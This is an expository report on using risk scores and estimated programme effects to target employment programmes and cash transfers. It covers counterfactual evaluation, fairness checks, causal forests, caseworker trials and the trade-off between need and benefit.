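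In another simulation by Boyer and colleagues, weights based on a wrong model of treatment overstated the squared error by 4.7%, and predictions from a wrong model of outcomes overstated it by 2.9%. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.2% of the truth in both cases. The researchers also used real data, the records of 4,149 American adults, to build models of heart disease risk without statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. For one of these risk models, the three methods put the error at 0.109, 0.086 and 0.090. The estimates should agree if the treatment and outcome models are right, so at least one of those two was probably wrong.

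### Simulated cases and hotline calls

Coston and colleagues first tested their method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. Without treatment, 40% of people would have had the bad outcome, and with treatment 4%. One group got treatment 71% of the time and the other 40%, and the recorded rate of bad outcomes was 17%. The ordinary model looked better than the counterfactual one when evaluated on recorded outcomes, but it was worse when evaluated on the true untreated outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the results based on the true untreated outcomes. Adding treatment as an input to the ordinary model did not solve the problem.

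This treatment removes 90% of the risk, far more than any labour market programme does. With a treatment that removed half the risk, the two models ranked people almost equally well, although the counterfactual model was still better calibrated. An employment service should expect an even smaller improvement from using the counterfactual model.

They then used more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 recorded items. A call counted as untreated if staff did not investigate it, and the outcome was whether another call about the child came within six months. The ordinary model again looked better when judged against recorded outcomes. The two models seemed about equally good when judged on uninvestigated calls alone, and the counterfactual model did better in the doubly robust evaluation.

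Nobody knows the true untreated outcomes of these children, and both the counterfactual model and the doubly robust evaluation assume that the records contain everything relevant. The researchers therefore also compared the models' predictions with social workers' later decisions. If each model flagged half of all calls, the counterfactual model would flag 73% of the children whom the agency later placed outside the home, and the ordinary model slightly more than half. Among investigated cases, the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62 for predicting placement, while the ordinary model's was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the weights. But since the agency itself decides on placement, the comparison shows that the counterfactual model agrees better with social workers, who may misjudge which children are in danger.

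### Programmes that start months after registration

A hotline call leads to one decision at one moment, whereas a jobseeker may start a course in her first month, her fifth or never. People who find work before they could start a course count as untreated, which makes going without a course look better than it is, as in the Swiss data. Suppose 40 of 100 new clients find work within three months, and half of the remaining 60 then start a course. If nobody took the course, half of the 60 would still be unemployed after a year, so the untreated risk is 30%. The 70 people who never took a course are the 40 who found work early and 30 others, 15 of whom become long-term unemployed. Their rate is 21%, which underestimates the untreated risk.

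Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, deal with this when they test a model. They follow everyone from the start, stop following a person when she departs from the option being studied (here, when she starts a programme), and give more weight to similar people who keep to it. In the example, the 30 people who stayed without a course count double, so the calculation covers 40 + 60 = 100 people, of whom 30 become long-term unemployed.

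In their simulations, testing a model only on people who were never treated made correct predictions look badly calibrated and exaggerated how well the model ranked people. The weighted method gave the right answer when its assumptions held. When the researchers broke an assumption, it was biased, but less than the simpler test in 58 of 64 comparisons. Such checks were rare at the time. The paper cites a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under a chosen treatment, and none of them tested its predictions this way.

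A test of risk predictions can still depend on the assumptions it is supposed to check. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) mainly evaluates its predictions by assuming that its estimates of treatment effects are correct. Weighting would have avoided this, but the data did not support the assumptions it requires.

### When past decisions allow no fair comparison

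Weighting can be impossible when a fixed rule decides who gets help. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes hospitals that give extra help to every patient above a set score on an index of readmission risk. This leaves no unhelped patients above that score to weight. A hospital could suspend the help for a while, or hold a lottery for it and test the model on the patients who lose.

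Only the untreated group in a lottery directly shows risk without help, which leaves fewer people for the test. Chen and colleagues therefore also use the treated patients, weighting them to resemble people who would or would not have been readmitted without help. They applied this method to a trial in which a Michigan hospital randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients would get check-in calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a new risk model predicted readmission better than its old index. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement required a trial of more than 1,000 patients using the control group alone, but only 200 using the new method. This reduction depends on good estimates of untreated risk and of the calls' effect, which are hard to get from 200 patients. Kentucky's lotteries among tied claimants could provide the same kind of test for an employment service, though only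 for people near the cut-off.

If caseworkers acted on things they did not record, an analyst can still estimate how wrong the score might be. Suppose they trained three-quarters of the motivated people and a quarter of the unmotivated. The risk estimated from the untreated records is now 65%, while the true risk is still 60%. The analyst does not know this but assumes, correctly in this case, that hidden factors changed anyone's odds of missing out on training by a factor of at most three. Among the people who trained, the rate of bad outcomes without training could then be as low as a third of the 65% seen in the untrained, and the rate of good outcomes as low as a third of 35%. The participants' untreated risk therefore lies between 22% and 88%, and the whole group's between 43% and 77%. This range contains the true risk but is too wide to rank many groups.

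*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to build a score instead of a range. Its main example is housing for homeless people, where caseworkers may learn about domestic violence in conversation and never log it. The method looks for the score that does best in the worst case the limits allow. It narrows the possibilities by requiring the untreated people, once weighted, to resemble the whole population, and by assuming that caseworkers used their private knowledge to help people in greater need. That assumption may be false in a job centre, since caseworkers who pick motivated people are favouring those in less need. An analyst can drop or reverse the assumption, but has to know whether caseworkers favoured people in greater or lesser need.

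The researchers tested the method on 15 public data sets to which they had added artificial treatment decisions and hidden confounding. With no confounding, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 6.6 points for a doubly robust score. At the strongest level of confounding, the gap was 23.5 points, and the new method cut it to 16.7. The ranking hardly improved at that level, where both scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the best possible ranking, so an agency that only needs to rank people would gain little. A score prepared for strong confounding was also less accurate than an ordinary weighted one when there was no confounding.

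### Equal error rates and unequal access to programmes

Past programmes also distort comparisons of a score's error rates between groups, such as women and men or citizens and migrants. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would become long-term unemployed without help, and a score flags exactly these people. Caseworkers send 30 of the flagged men, and no women, to a course that always works. The records then show 70 men who avoided long-term unemployment, 30 of whom had been flagged, so the false alarm rate is 43% for men and zero for women. An ordinary fairness check based on these rates would indicate bias against men, even though the score correctly identifies everyone of either sex who needs help. To equalise the rates, a developer would have to stop flagging some men who need help or start flagging some women who do not.

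Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a school where only boys can attend tutoring, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. The same false alarms appear if girls can attend but the tutor is effective only for boys, so either unequal access or unequal effects can mislead the check. The researchers propose measuring error rates on untreated outcomes instead, using the doubly robust estimator. They prove that equality on recorded outcomes carries over to untreated outcomes only under a balance condition. Equal rates of bad outcomes, for example, carry over if group membership is unrelated to who gets treatment and to how people fare with it, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

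They also ran a standard fairness correction on their simulated data. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment, the original scores averaged 50% in both groups. The correction equalised average scores among people who were recorded as having the bad outcome. But among those who would have had it without treatment, the average fell to 42% in the group with more past treatment and 36% in the group with less, so the correction further disadvantaged the people who had already got less help. These results assume that treatment removed 90% of the risk. When it removed 70%, the gap between the groups was only one point. The fairness-constrained scores that Zezulka and Genin tested on Swiss data also used recorded outcomes, but the Swiss programmes had such weak effects that this error was probably small on average.

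Good evidence shows that access to programmes differs between groups, though not always in the same direction. *Good intentions and Matthew effects*, a review of 87 programme evaluations from 14 countries, found signs that programmes tend to miss the disadvantaged groups it looked at, immigrants and people with few skills. In Finland, the OECD found that participants in labour market training were 4 percentage points more likely than other jobseekers to be men, but also 4 points more likely to be foreign nationals. The quality of the programmes matters too. *Compensation or competition* (Auer and Fossati, 2020) used Swiss records that included measures of employability, and found that caseworkers sent immigrants disproportionately to programmes that do little, while Swiss citizens were more likely to get useful training. Recorded outcomes would then understate citizens' untreated risk more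 than immigrants', and so exaggerate the difference in need between them.

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss errors that affect people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, measure error rates for every combination of characteristics, comparing predictions with the outcomes people would have had without treatment. They applied this method to a hospital system's COVID-19 risk score, using data on 3,519 patients and counting transfer to a specialised hospital as the treatment. Most of the unfairness was between patients above and below 55, with some differences by race within each age group. But some groups were too small for the estimates to be of much use, and for younger Black patients the researchers could not calculate a margin of error for missed cases.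 To check its score for older migrant women, an employment service would need records of many such women who took no programme.

### Two equal risks, two different effects

Even if an agency overcame all these difficulties, it would know only who is likely to do badly without help. Coston and colleagues designed their tests for services that want to act on the riskiest cases, and they note that a service looking for the people who respond best would need other measures. Such a service also has to predict each person's risk with help, as Keogh and van Geloven did for liver transplants. For patients on the American waiting list, they predicted the three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant, both without a transplant (54.1% on average) and with one (11.7%). Someone allocating a donated liver can compare the two risks for each patient.

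A model of untreated risk estimates how people would fare without a programme, but not how much the programme would help them. It gives groups A and B the same score of 60%. To find out whether training would help B as much as it helped A, an agency has to estimate programme effects.

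## Assigning programmes by estimated effect

Once an agency has estimated what each programme would do for each jobseeker, it can allocate places by those estimates instead of by risk. Most employment services offer several programmes, so they have to decide which programme each person gets as well as who gets one. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) write the rule as choosing the option r with the best expected outcome, E[Yr | X], for a client with characteristics X, where one of the options is no programme.

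### From a list of courses to an assignment

Analysts first decide which options to compare. Switzerland officially had 43 types of programme when Behncke, Frölich and Lechner built a system of this kind for its employment offices. For Basel, they merged these into five groups, such as computer courses and employment programmes, because narrower groups would have had too few past participants and individual courses change from year to year. Each option also had to make sense for every client, so they put German courses for immigrants and foreign-language courses for Swiss citizens in the same group. The caseworker then chose the specific course.

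The analysts also need to choose an outcome to predict. The Swiss system predicted how many of the next 12 months a client would spend in stable employment, meaning jobs that lasted at least three months. For one client, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job search or personality course. Such a short window favours no programme over any long course, for the reasons given in the section on proxy labels.

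When places are limited, giving them first to the people who would gain most may not produce the largest total gain. Suppose one training place and one wage subsidy remain for two jobseekers, Anna and Ben. Training would add six months of work for Anna and five for Ben, and the subsidy would add five for Anna and one for Ben. If Anna gets the training because her gain is the largest, Ben gets the subsidy and the total is seven months. If Ben gets the training and Anna gets the subsidy, the total is ten. A computer can search for such swaps among thousands of people.

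### How a causal forest works

The New York study of reminders used a causal forest to estimate effects. The method builds many decision trees, each of which divides past clients into groups and compares participants with non-participants inside each group:

1. Draw a random part of the records and divide it in two. One half will determine the groups and the other will measure the effects, so that a fluke in the first half does not also inflate the measurement.
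2. In the first half, try out ways of splitting people in two, such as by age or education, and keep the split that makes the programme's effects in the two groups most different.
3. Split each group again in the same way, until the groups are too small to divide further.
4. In the second half, calculate the effect in each final group as the difference in average outcomes between participants and non-participants.
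5. Repeat all this with other random parts of the records, and average the results.

Suppose a course lowers long-term unemployment by 10 percentage points on average. Splitting people at age 40 gives effects of 12 and 8 points, while splitting them by how well they speak the local language gives 18 and 2. The tree splits on language because the effects differ more between those two groups. A new client belongs to one final group in every tree, and her estimated effect is the average over those groups.

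When caseworkers chose the participants, a difference in outcomes between participants and non-participants in the same group may reflect the caseworkers' choices rather than the programme's effect. The modified causal forest, which Michael Lechner developed for such data, therefore favours splits that also separate people with different chances of getting the programme. People in the same group then had similar chances, at least as far as the records show. The method can also handle several programmes at once.

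### Measuring what a ranking is worth

An agency should test its estimates of effects on people whose data it did not use to produce them. The cleanest test uses a trial. For example, the agency could assign a course by lottery, then sort the people in the trial into quarters by their predicted benefit.

| Quarter, by predicted benefit | Predicted fall in risk (points) | Long-term unemployed without the course | With the course | Actual fall (points) |
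|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 50% | 36% | 14 |
| Second | 12 | 62% | 52% | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 45% | 37% | 8 |
| Lowest | −2 | 55% | 55% | 0 |

If there are places for a quarter of these people, filling them by estimated effect prevents 14 cases per hundred places, 6 more than a lottery, which prevents 8. Choosing the quarter with the highest untreated risk would prevent 10. An analyst who relied on the predictions would have put the effect ranking's advantage over a lottery at 11, nearly twice its actual size. Repeating the calculation for the top 10%, 20% and so on gives a curve of this advantage at each budget.

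With several programmes, weights like those in the New York study give an estimate of a rule's average outcome:

The average outcome under an assignment rule can be estimated as (1/n) × the sum of Y / (the person's chance of getting the option they got), taken over people who happened to get the option the rule would have chosen. Here Y is a person's outcome and n is the number of people in the whole sample, including those who got a different option.

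The agency knows these chances if it used a lottery. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from ordinary records, and unmeasured confounding can bias the test as well as the estimates.

### Simulated gains in three countries

Lechner and Smith (2007), in *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, used Swiss records from 1998 to compare caseworkers' choices with other ways of filling the same programme places. Caseworkers did about as well as random assignment. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006), in *Statistical Assistance for Programme Selection*, estimate that assigning people by predicted outcome would have raised the employment rate a year later by nearly 8 percentage points with the same places, and by 14 points with unlimited places. They add that when places are limited, some jobseekers would be worse off because others would take their places.

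German results are similar for caseworkers' assignments but more modest for assignment by estimated effect. Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, studied 302,626 welfare recipients, most of whom had long been out of work. Some started one of three short programmes in early 2010: training in how to apply for jobs, help with obstacles to employment, or placement by a private agency. All three raised employment on average, by 26 to 54 days over three years. The researchers then simulated other ways of assigning places to 10,000 randomly chosen people.

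| Who gets the places | Average days in regular work over three years |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 171.25 |
| Random draw | 171.26 |
| People longest out of work first | 172.03 |
| Simple rule with up to 16 groups | 174.40 |
| Best estimated assignment, same number of places | 178.16 |
| Best estimated assignment, unlimited places | 222.39 |

Goller and colleagues' best assignment with the same programme places would move about 28% of people into, out of or between programmes. These people would gain an average of 24 days in work each, or 14%. The paper calls this "14% higher effects", but the 14% is the increase in days worked, not in the programme effect. Across everyone, the gain is seven days, or 4%. Because only 16% of the sample took part, the programmes had added about six days per person, so better assignment would in theory more than double their benefit.

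As in the Swiss simulation, the real gain is probably smaller, because the same estimates were used to choose the assignment and to judge it. In five of six comparisons (three programmes, for women and men separately), the estimated effects varied less between people than the average standard error of a single estimate, so chance alone could produce that much variation. The exception was placement services for women, which also had significantly larger effects in western Germany and in districts with low unemployment, further evidence that the differences are real.

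The simple rule captures just under half of the estimated gain and uses only five characteristics, including past income, gender and the type of local labour market. A caseworker can follow it on paper, and its consequences are easy to see. Men who had earned less than €1,044 in the previous year get no programme. Placement services were the most effective programme for men, but the rule gives men no places because women benefit more from them. The rule also favours people in western Germany, and Goller and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between east and west.

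*Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) examined about 60,000 people in Flanders who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Over 30 months, vocational courses of less than six months added 3.4 months of employment and longer ones added one month. Orientation training, which helps people settle on an occupation, reduced employment by 1.4 months. Reassigning people without changing the number of places would raise time in employment by nearly 20% and cut time in unemployment by 8%. The 20% probably applies to participants rather than all jobseekers, since only 6% of the sample took one of these programmes.

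A rule that sorts people into at most eight groups achieved similar employment gains, but only half the reduction in unemployment. It assigns vocational training to people over 28 from eastern EU countries, and orientation training to people from other foreign countries who speak little Dutch. Orientation training has the worst average result of the programmes, but the estimates suggest that this second group is an exception. Recent migrants with little Dutch gained most from the programmes, and the effect lasted after the courses ended.

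### Advice that caseworkers ignored

The Swiss government paid for a trial to test whether such gains were achievable in practice. In 2005, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner randomly gave 146 caseworkers in 21 offices access to the predictions, while 137 colleagues worked without them. The models used the records of 460,442 earlier jobseekers, and the researchers updated each client's predictions every two weeks. Caseworkers could look them up online and remained free to choose any programme.

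Caseworkers with access to the predictions looked them up for only 37% of their clients, and 15% of these caseworkers never looked at any. The programme chosen matched the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, whether or not their caseworker had access. Caseworkers did not follow the advice more often for clients whose predictions they had viewed. With no change in programmes, there was no clear effect on employment. The trial therefore could not show whether the advice was good, because caseworkers did not take it.

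Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more than the software, or feared that it would later limit their freedom. They propose paying caseworkers to comply during a pilot, so that researchers can at least test the recommendations. Another explanation is that many caseworkers had a different aim. In a survey, 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, 35% said lasting employment, and only 25% said a quick return to work. The software maximised stable employment within a year, which is closest to a quick return to work, the goal that the fewest caseworkers chose.

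North American systems had also met resistance. Canada developed one between 1994 and 1999 but never used it, because staff feared for their jobs and there were concerns about data protection. Georgia tried one in two offices and soon stopped. The exception was a pilot in Michigan that compared targeted with random referrals of welfare recipients to services. Targeting improved employment cost-effectively.

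A later trial in Amsterdam tested whether caseworkers would change their minds if they saw the evidence themselves. Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs*, randomly assigned caseworkers to five sets of instructions for new welfare recipients. Under three of them, caseworkers were to favour one programme: counselling, an eight-week job search course, or direct matching to vacancies, often with a trial period or wage subsidy. Under the fourth they were to offer no help, and under the fifth they could choose as usual. The instructions changed every three months, so caseworkers gained experience with several approaches.

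Clients left welfare sooner under direct matching and under the caseworkers' usual choices than with no help. Counselling made no significant difference. Clients whose caseworkers favoured the job search course earned about €1,800 less in the following year than those offered nothing, possibly because the course steered them towards temporary work with few hours.

The researchers presented these results at every office and then surveyed the caseworkers. Of the 36 who answered the questions about programmes, 43% considered direct matching less useful than they had before the experiment, and 31% intended to use the job search course more often. Some objected to direct matching because it gave employers free labour, so, as in Switzerland, they were considering something other than the effect on employment.

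The Amsterdam results also suggest that an agency may be able to improve how it assigns programmes without individual predictions. Bolhaar and colleagues found little evidence that effects differed between clients, apart from weak signs that the job search course did not harm the most disadvantaged. Offering the course to fewer of the clients with good prospects would have achieved much of the possible gain. Individual assignment still lacks good evidence from everyday use, and a January 2025 review by Eppel and colleagues found a large gap in field evaluations of whether profiling and targeting systems direct help to those who benefit most.

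### Noise, hidden differences and missing comparisons

Choosing the best of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gain. Suppose six options are equally good for a jobseeker, and each estimate has an independent standard error of one month. The option that looks best will appear about 1.3 months better than the average option, although she would gain nothing by taking it. The Swiss software therefore showed caseworkers every option that was statistically hard to distinguish from the best, which for some clients meant every option on the list. Goller and colleagues tried moving only people with statistically significant gains, which reduced the estimated benefit of unlimited places from 51 days to 37. Larger samples and simpler rules also help, but many data sets are too small for estimated effects to improve on ranking by risk, as the reanalysis of five trials showed.

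Unmeasured confounding is harder to detect. Goller and colleagues used a placebo test, which estimates a programme's effect on something that happened before the programme began. They took people who had also been unemployed at the end of 2007 and compared how many days future participants and non-participants had worked in 2008. A programme that started in 2010 cannot have changed employment in 2008, so any remaining difference must come from the people themselves. The differences were about one or two days for the three programmes in the study. The researchers dropped a fourth programme, work experience inside a firm, because the differences were 15 days for men and 9 for women, probably because firms had a say in whom they took. The small differences for the other three are encouraging but do not rule out confounding, since a caseworker may have responded to something that changed after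 2008, such as a client's motivation.

People who find work before any programme starts make having no programme look better than it is, as in the Swiss data from 2003. The system in the Swiss trial avoided this by redefining the option as "no programme now, but perhaps later". Each estimate then compares starting a course now with waiting, among people still unemployed at that point. Caseworkers face the same choice at each meeting. But some of the people who wait start the same course a month later, so the estimate does not measure what would happen if the agency abolished the course.

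Some comparisons are impossible because a group never received one of the options. Nearly everyone who took a Dutch course in Flanders was a foreigner with limited Dutch, and too few similar people had gone without one, so Cockx and colleagues had to leave these courses out. They also excluded intensive counselling because of its placebo test, on-the-job training because participants had already found an employer, and other programmes that were too small, too varied or too long. This left 3,640 (21%) of the 17,258 people who had started a programme. An agency that followed their rule would still need another way to assign most of its places. A new programme has the same problem at first because it has no past participants.

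### When a programme grows

Goller and colleagues assume that the German programmes were too small to affect other jobseekers. An agency cannot rely on this assumption if it expands the programmes that look best.

Suppose 200 people in a town are looking for work, and half of them would find it without any programme. The agency trains 100 of them, after which 60 of the trained and 44 of the untrained find jobs. Comparing the two groups suggests that training raised employment by 16 percentage points. But 104 people found work instead of 100, so training 100 people produced only four extra jobs. The other apparent gains were jobs that untrained people would have had. As in Kentucky, a lottery within the town would not reveal this.

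Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed a French trial to measure such displacement, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers in each local area who would be offered intensive placement help, from none to all, and then chose the individuals by lottery. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who got no help, especially where the labour market was weak, so the net benefit was very small.

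If every participant displaces other jobseekers to the same extent, displacement does not change the order of a ranking by estimated effect, but the agency overestimates what it will achieve. The order can change if some participants displace more people than others. For example, a course that qualifies people for jobs employers cannot fill should displace fewer people than one that helps them apply faster for vacancies with many applicants.

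### Filling some places by lottery

An agency can produce the missing data by filling some places at random. This removes unmeasured confounding and lets groups try options they were never given before. But people who are not selected have to stay out of the programme long enough for a comparison, which harms those it would have helped.

The better the usual rule is at preventing long-term unemployment, the more extra cases a lottery leads to. Suppose an agency has 1,000 places a year, and its rule prevents 15 cases per 100 places, while a lottery would prevent 10. Filling 100 places by lottery would then lead to five extra cases a year. With 100 winners and 100 losers each year, the agency would need about four years to detect an average effect of 10 percentage points, using the sample sizes given earlier. Detecting that the effect is 10 points larger for high-risk people would take more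 than 15 years. A national service with 10,000 places that filled the same share by lottery could detect that difference in under two years, with about 50 extra cases a year.

The Amsterdam trial had other drawbacks. To ease ethical concerns, the researchers let caseworkers depart from instructions that did not suit a client. As a result, only 36% of clients in the job search group took the course, which made its effect harder to measure. The welfare agency wanted as few people as possible in the group without help. At one office, an interim manager told staff to ignore the experiment, and the researchers lost a fifth of their sample.

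An agency can draw lots without lowering the expected benefit when two jobseekers have the same estimated effect, or when two programmes look equally good for one person. Kentucky applied this principle when it held lotteries among claimants with tied scores. An agency with estimates as noisy as the German ones would have many more ties to break, because it could less often tell who would gain more.

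## The case for ranking by risk

Many agencies will go on ranking their clients by risk, because estimating who gains from a programme takes large samples and detailed records. Four arguments support this practice. People in greater need may have a stronger claim to help, some kinds of help work for nearly everyone who needs them, risk is easier to estimate than programme effects, and an agency may do more good by buying extra places than by improving its predictions. Only some of these arguments still hold when past programmes have distorted the score, so that it no longer measures untreated risk.

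### When need and benefit point to different people

Suppose a training course has one place left. Maria is 58, has a bad back and lives in a town whose main employer has closed. Jonas is 30 and left school early.

| | People like Maria | People like Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk of long-term unemployment | 70% | 60% |
| Risk with the course | 64% | 45% |
| Cases prevented per 100 places | 6 | 15 |

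Maria has the greater need, but Jonas would benefit more from a place. An agency that gives 100 places to people like Maria instead of people like Jonas ends up with nine more cases of long-term unemployment. It can justify this if preventing a case among people like Maria is worth at least 2.5 times (15/6) as much as preventing one among people like Jonas.

Giving more weight to helping Maria than to helping Jonas requires a reason beyond her higher risk, because if the course works, it spares either of them a year without a job. Maria may have less money to fall back on, or may face three years out of work where Jonas faces one. The agency may also believe that people with the worst prospects have the first claim to a chance, even a small one. That belief is easier to defend for cash or a caseworker's time, which are worth having in themselves, than for a compulsory course. If the course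 does nothing for people like Maria, a place on it gives her no chance, however much weight the agency puts on her needs.

Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for helping the people at highest risk first. They object when an agency calls this the efficient choice without checking whether it is, and they want the agency to state its moral reasons openly.

The argument from need works only if people are ranked by their untreated risk. Suppose half of the earlier clients like Maria had received a wage subsidy that cut their risk by 24 percentage points, and nobody like Jonas had. The recorded risk for people like Maria would be 70 − 12 = 58%, below the 60% for people like Jonas. An agency that wanted to put the neediest first would then give the place to Jonas. It would happen to prevent more cases, but it would pass over people like Maria, whose untreated risk is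 higher.

### How strong the preference must be: cash transfers in Kenya

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a trial of cash grants, which Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. The charity GiveDirectly gave poor households in rural western Kenya about $1,000 each ($1,871 after adjusting for local prices), or three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. Only households with thatched roofs were eligible, and a lottery decided which of 653 villages got the money.

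The researchers used data on 4,749 eligible households, including 16 characteristics that poverty programmes commonly collect, such as household size and livestock. They used these to predict how much each household would consume per person without the grant, and how much the grant would raise its total consumption. The predictions for each household came from models built on other households. The researchers then compared the neediest half with the half predicted to gain most. The table shows the actual outcomes for both groups, in dollars per year adjusted for local prices.

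| | Neediest half | Most responsive half |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant | about $500 | about $910 |
| Rise in the household's consumption | $247 | $405 |
| People in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Only 26% of the neediest half were also in the most responsive half, compared with the 50% expected if need and response were unrelated.

Household size explains much of the conflict between ranking by need and ranking by response. Every household got the same sum, and larger households had higher living standards without it and gained more in total from it. Per person, the gain was larger in the neediest half, at roughly $83 compared with $67 in the other half. Ranking by response would also have moved money away from households where a widow answered the survey. These made up 36% of the neediest households and 12% of the most responsive.

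The researchers next worked out which half of all households a planner should choose if an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In their main formula, the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes y dollars is proportional to e^(−αy), so a larger α means a stronger preference for the poor. The second column gives, for each α, how many times as much a dollar counts for someone who consumes $500 as for someone who consumes $910.

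| α | Relative value of a dollar at $500 | Share of the neediest half chosen | Share of the most responsive half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | over 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | over 450 | 96% | 29% |

Even a mild preference for the poor changes the selection considerably. But to choose nearly all of the neediest households, the planner has to value a dollar for a household at $500 more than 20 times as highly as a dollar for one at $910. The published paper concludes that ranking by need alone is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". In a working paper with the same title, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) had made a stronger claim, which the last two rows contradict: that for every α in this range the planner would choose at least as many of the most responsive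 households as of the neediest.

A second formula, in which the value of a dollar is proportional to y^(−ρ), gives more support to ranking by need. With ρ = 2, the planner chooses 53% of the neediest half and 68% of the most responsive half. With ρ = 4, the planner chooses 64% and 59%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe 2 to 4 as the standard range for ρ, so a planner with preferences in that range would choose similar numbers from both halves and follow neither ranking strictly.

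The halves clearly differ in need, but it is less certain that they differ in response. When an algorithm selected the characteristics, the gap in consumption gains shrank from $158 to $89. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate ran from a $241 advantage for the most responsive half to a $65 advantage for the neediest.

The working paper also suggests a way to soften the conflict. If one programme goes to the people who respond best to it, there is a stronger case for aiming other programmes at the neediest, especially programmes that remove whatever stops them from benefiting. For example, an employment service could give Jonas the course and look for a wage subsidy for Maria. This works only if the service has more than one kind of help to offer and some idea of what each does.

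### When one kind of help is enough

Ranking by risk can also be the most effective rule, whatever an agency thinks about need. A forecast was enough to make the decision in the umbrella example from the first section, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2015. Liu and colleagues contrast that example with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The doctor cannot decide from a forecast of the patient's outcome alone, because the drug may change that outcome. A labour market programme may likewise change the outcomes of the people who take part.

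As explained in the section on trials, a risk forecast is still enough to rank people if the programme harms nobody and, at every level of risk, prevents the bad outcome for the same share of those who would otherwise have it. If the programme instead lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, ranking by risk does no worse than any other order.

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines the more common situation, in which people do badly for different reasons. In its simplest example, a good outcome requires two hidden conditions. Suppose 1,600 jobseekers each need up-to-date skills and childcare to find work. A quarter lack the skills and a quarter lack childcare, each independently of the other.

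| What they lack | Jobseekers | Find work without help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | Yes |
| Skills only | 300 | No |
| Childcare only | 300 | No |
| Both | 100 | No |

Suppose a perfect forecast flags the 700 people who will not find work without help. If the agency sends all of them on a skills course, 300 get jobs. A skills test flags 400 people, and sending them on the course also leads to 300 jobs. The test predicts unemployment less well than the forecast, but using it takes 300 fewer course places.

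The paper proves that, when conditions and outcomes are yes-or-no, as they are here, a forecast of the outcome is the most useful thing to measure only if a single action is decisive. A decisive action improves the outcome for everyone, whatever their circumstances. In the example, a guaranteed public job would be decisive because it would put all 700 people in work. Few employment services have anything comparable. Austrian training, course subsidies and temporary jobs raised employment among people with poor prospects by an estimated 2 to 7 percentage points, which leaves most of them out of work.

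However, the theorem assumes that the agency measures the same things for everyone, and many agencies work in two steps, scoring everyone first and then interviewing only those flagged. If caseworkers interview the 700 flagged jobseekers and find out what each one lacks, they can offer 300 people the course and another 300 childcare. That puts 600 people in work, and the caseworkers don't have to interview the 900 who will manage alone. The Dutch service uses its score in roughly this way, to decide who gets an early interview. Real scores are far from perfect, so such a service will miss some people who need help. But the score only has to identify whom to interview, and caseworkers choose the programme based on what they learn in the interview.

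This argument depends on untreated risk more than the other three do, because the better an action works, the more it lowers the recorded risk of the people who received it. If many people in a group had already received guaranteed public jobs, the group could rank below one that had received no help, and the agency would then take the jobs away from the people who most depended on them.

### A precise score against a noisy estimate

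An agency may choose participants better by risk than by estimated effect, even if effects vary in ways that risk does not capture, because it can measure risk more accurately. Suppose a course lowers long-term unemployment from 70% to 58% in a high-risk group and from 50% to 42% in a low-risk group, reductions of 12 and 8 percentage points. The agency does not know these effects, but it has run a lottery with 100 participants and 100 non-participants in each group.

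The non-participants' outcomes will put the two risks in the right order in more than 99% of such lotteries. The estimated effects will be in the right order only 66% of the time, because each effect is a difference between two uncertain rates and the gap to detect is 4 points instead of 20. To get the effects in the right order 95% of the time, the agency would need about 1,600 participants and 1,600 non-participants in each group.

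If the effects are swapped, so that the low-risk group gains 12 points and the high-risk group 8, ranking by risk is almost always wrong, while the noisy estimates are still right 66% of the time. With this much data, the agency should therefore rank by risk only if other evidence makes it at least two-thirds confident that high-risk people gain more. The Swiss results for vocational training might justify that much confidence. But the assumption that high-risk people gain more can fail badly, as it did in New York, where reminders did least for the students who seemed to need them most.

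The Kenyan data show how much the results can depend on the method. When the researchers used ordinary linear regression instead of a causal forest, the model predicted that grants would raise consumption by $821 in the half it ranked as most responsive and $450 in the half it ranked as neediest. The actual gains were $351 and $335. A planner who used that model to target the most responsive households would have passed over poorer ones for an extra gain of only $16. Sharma and Wilder likewise found that most of their five trials recorded too little data to predict who would benefit.

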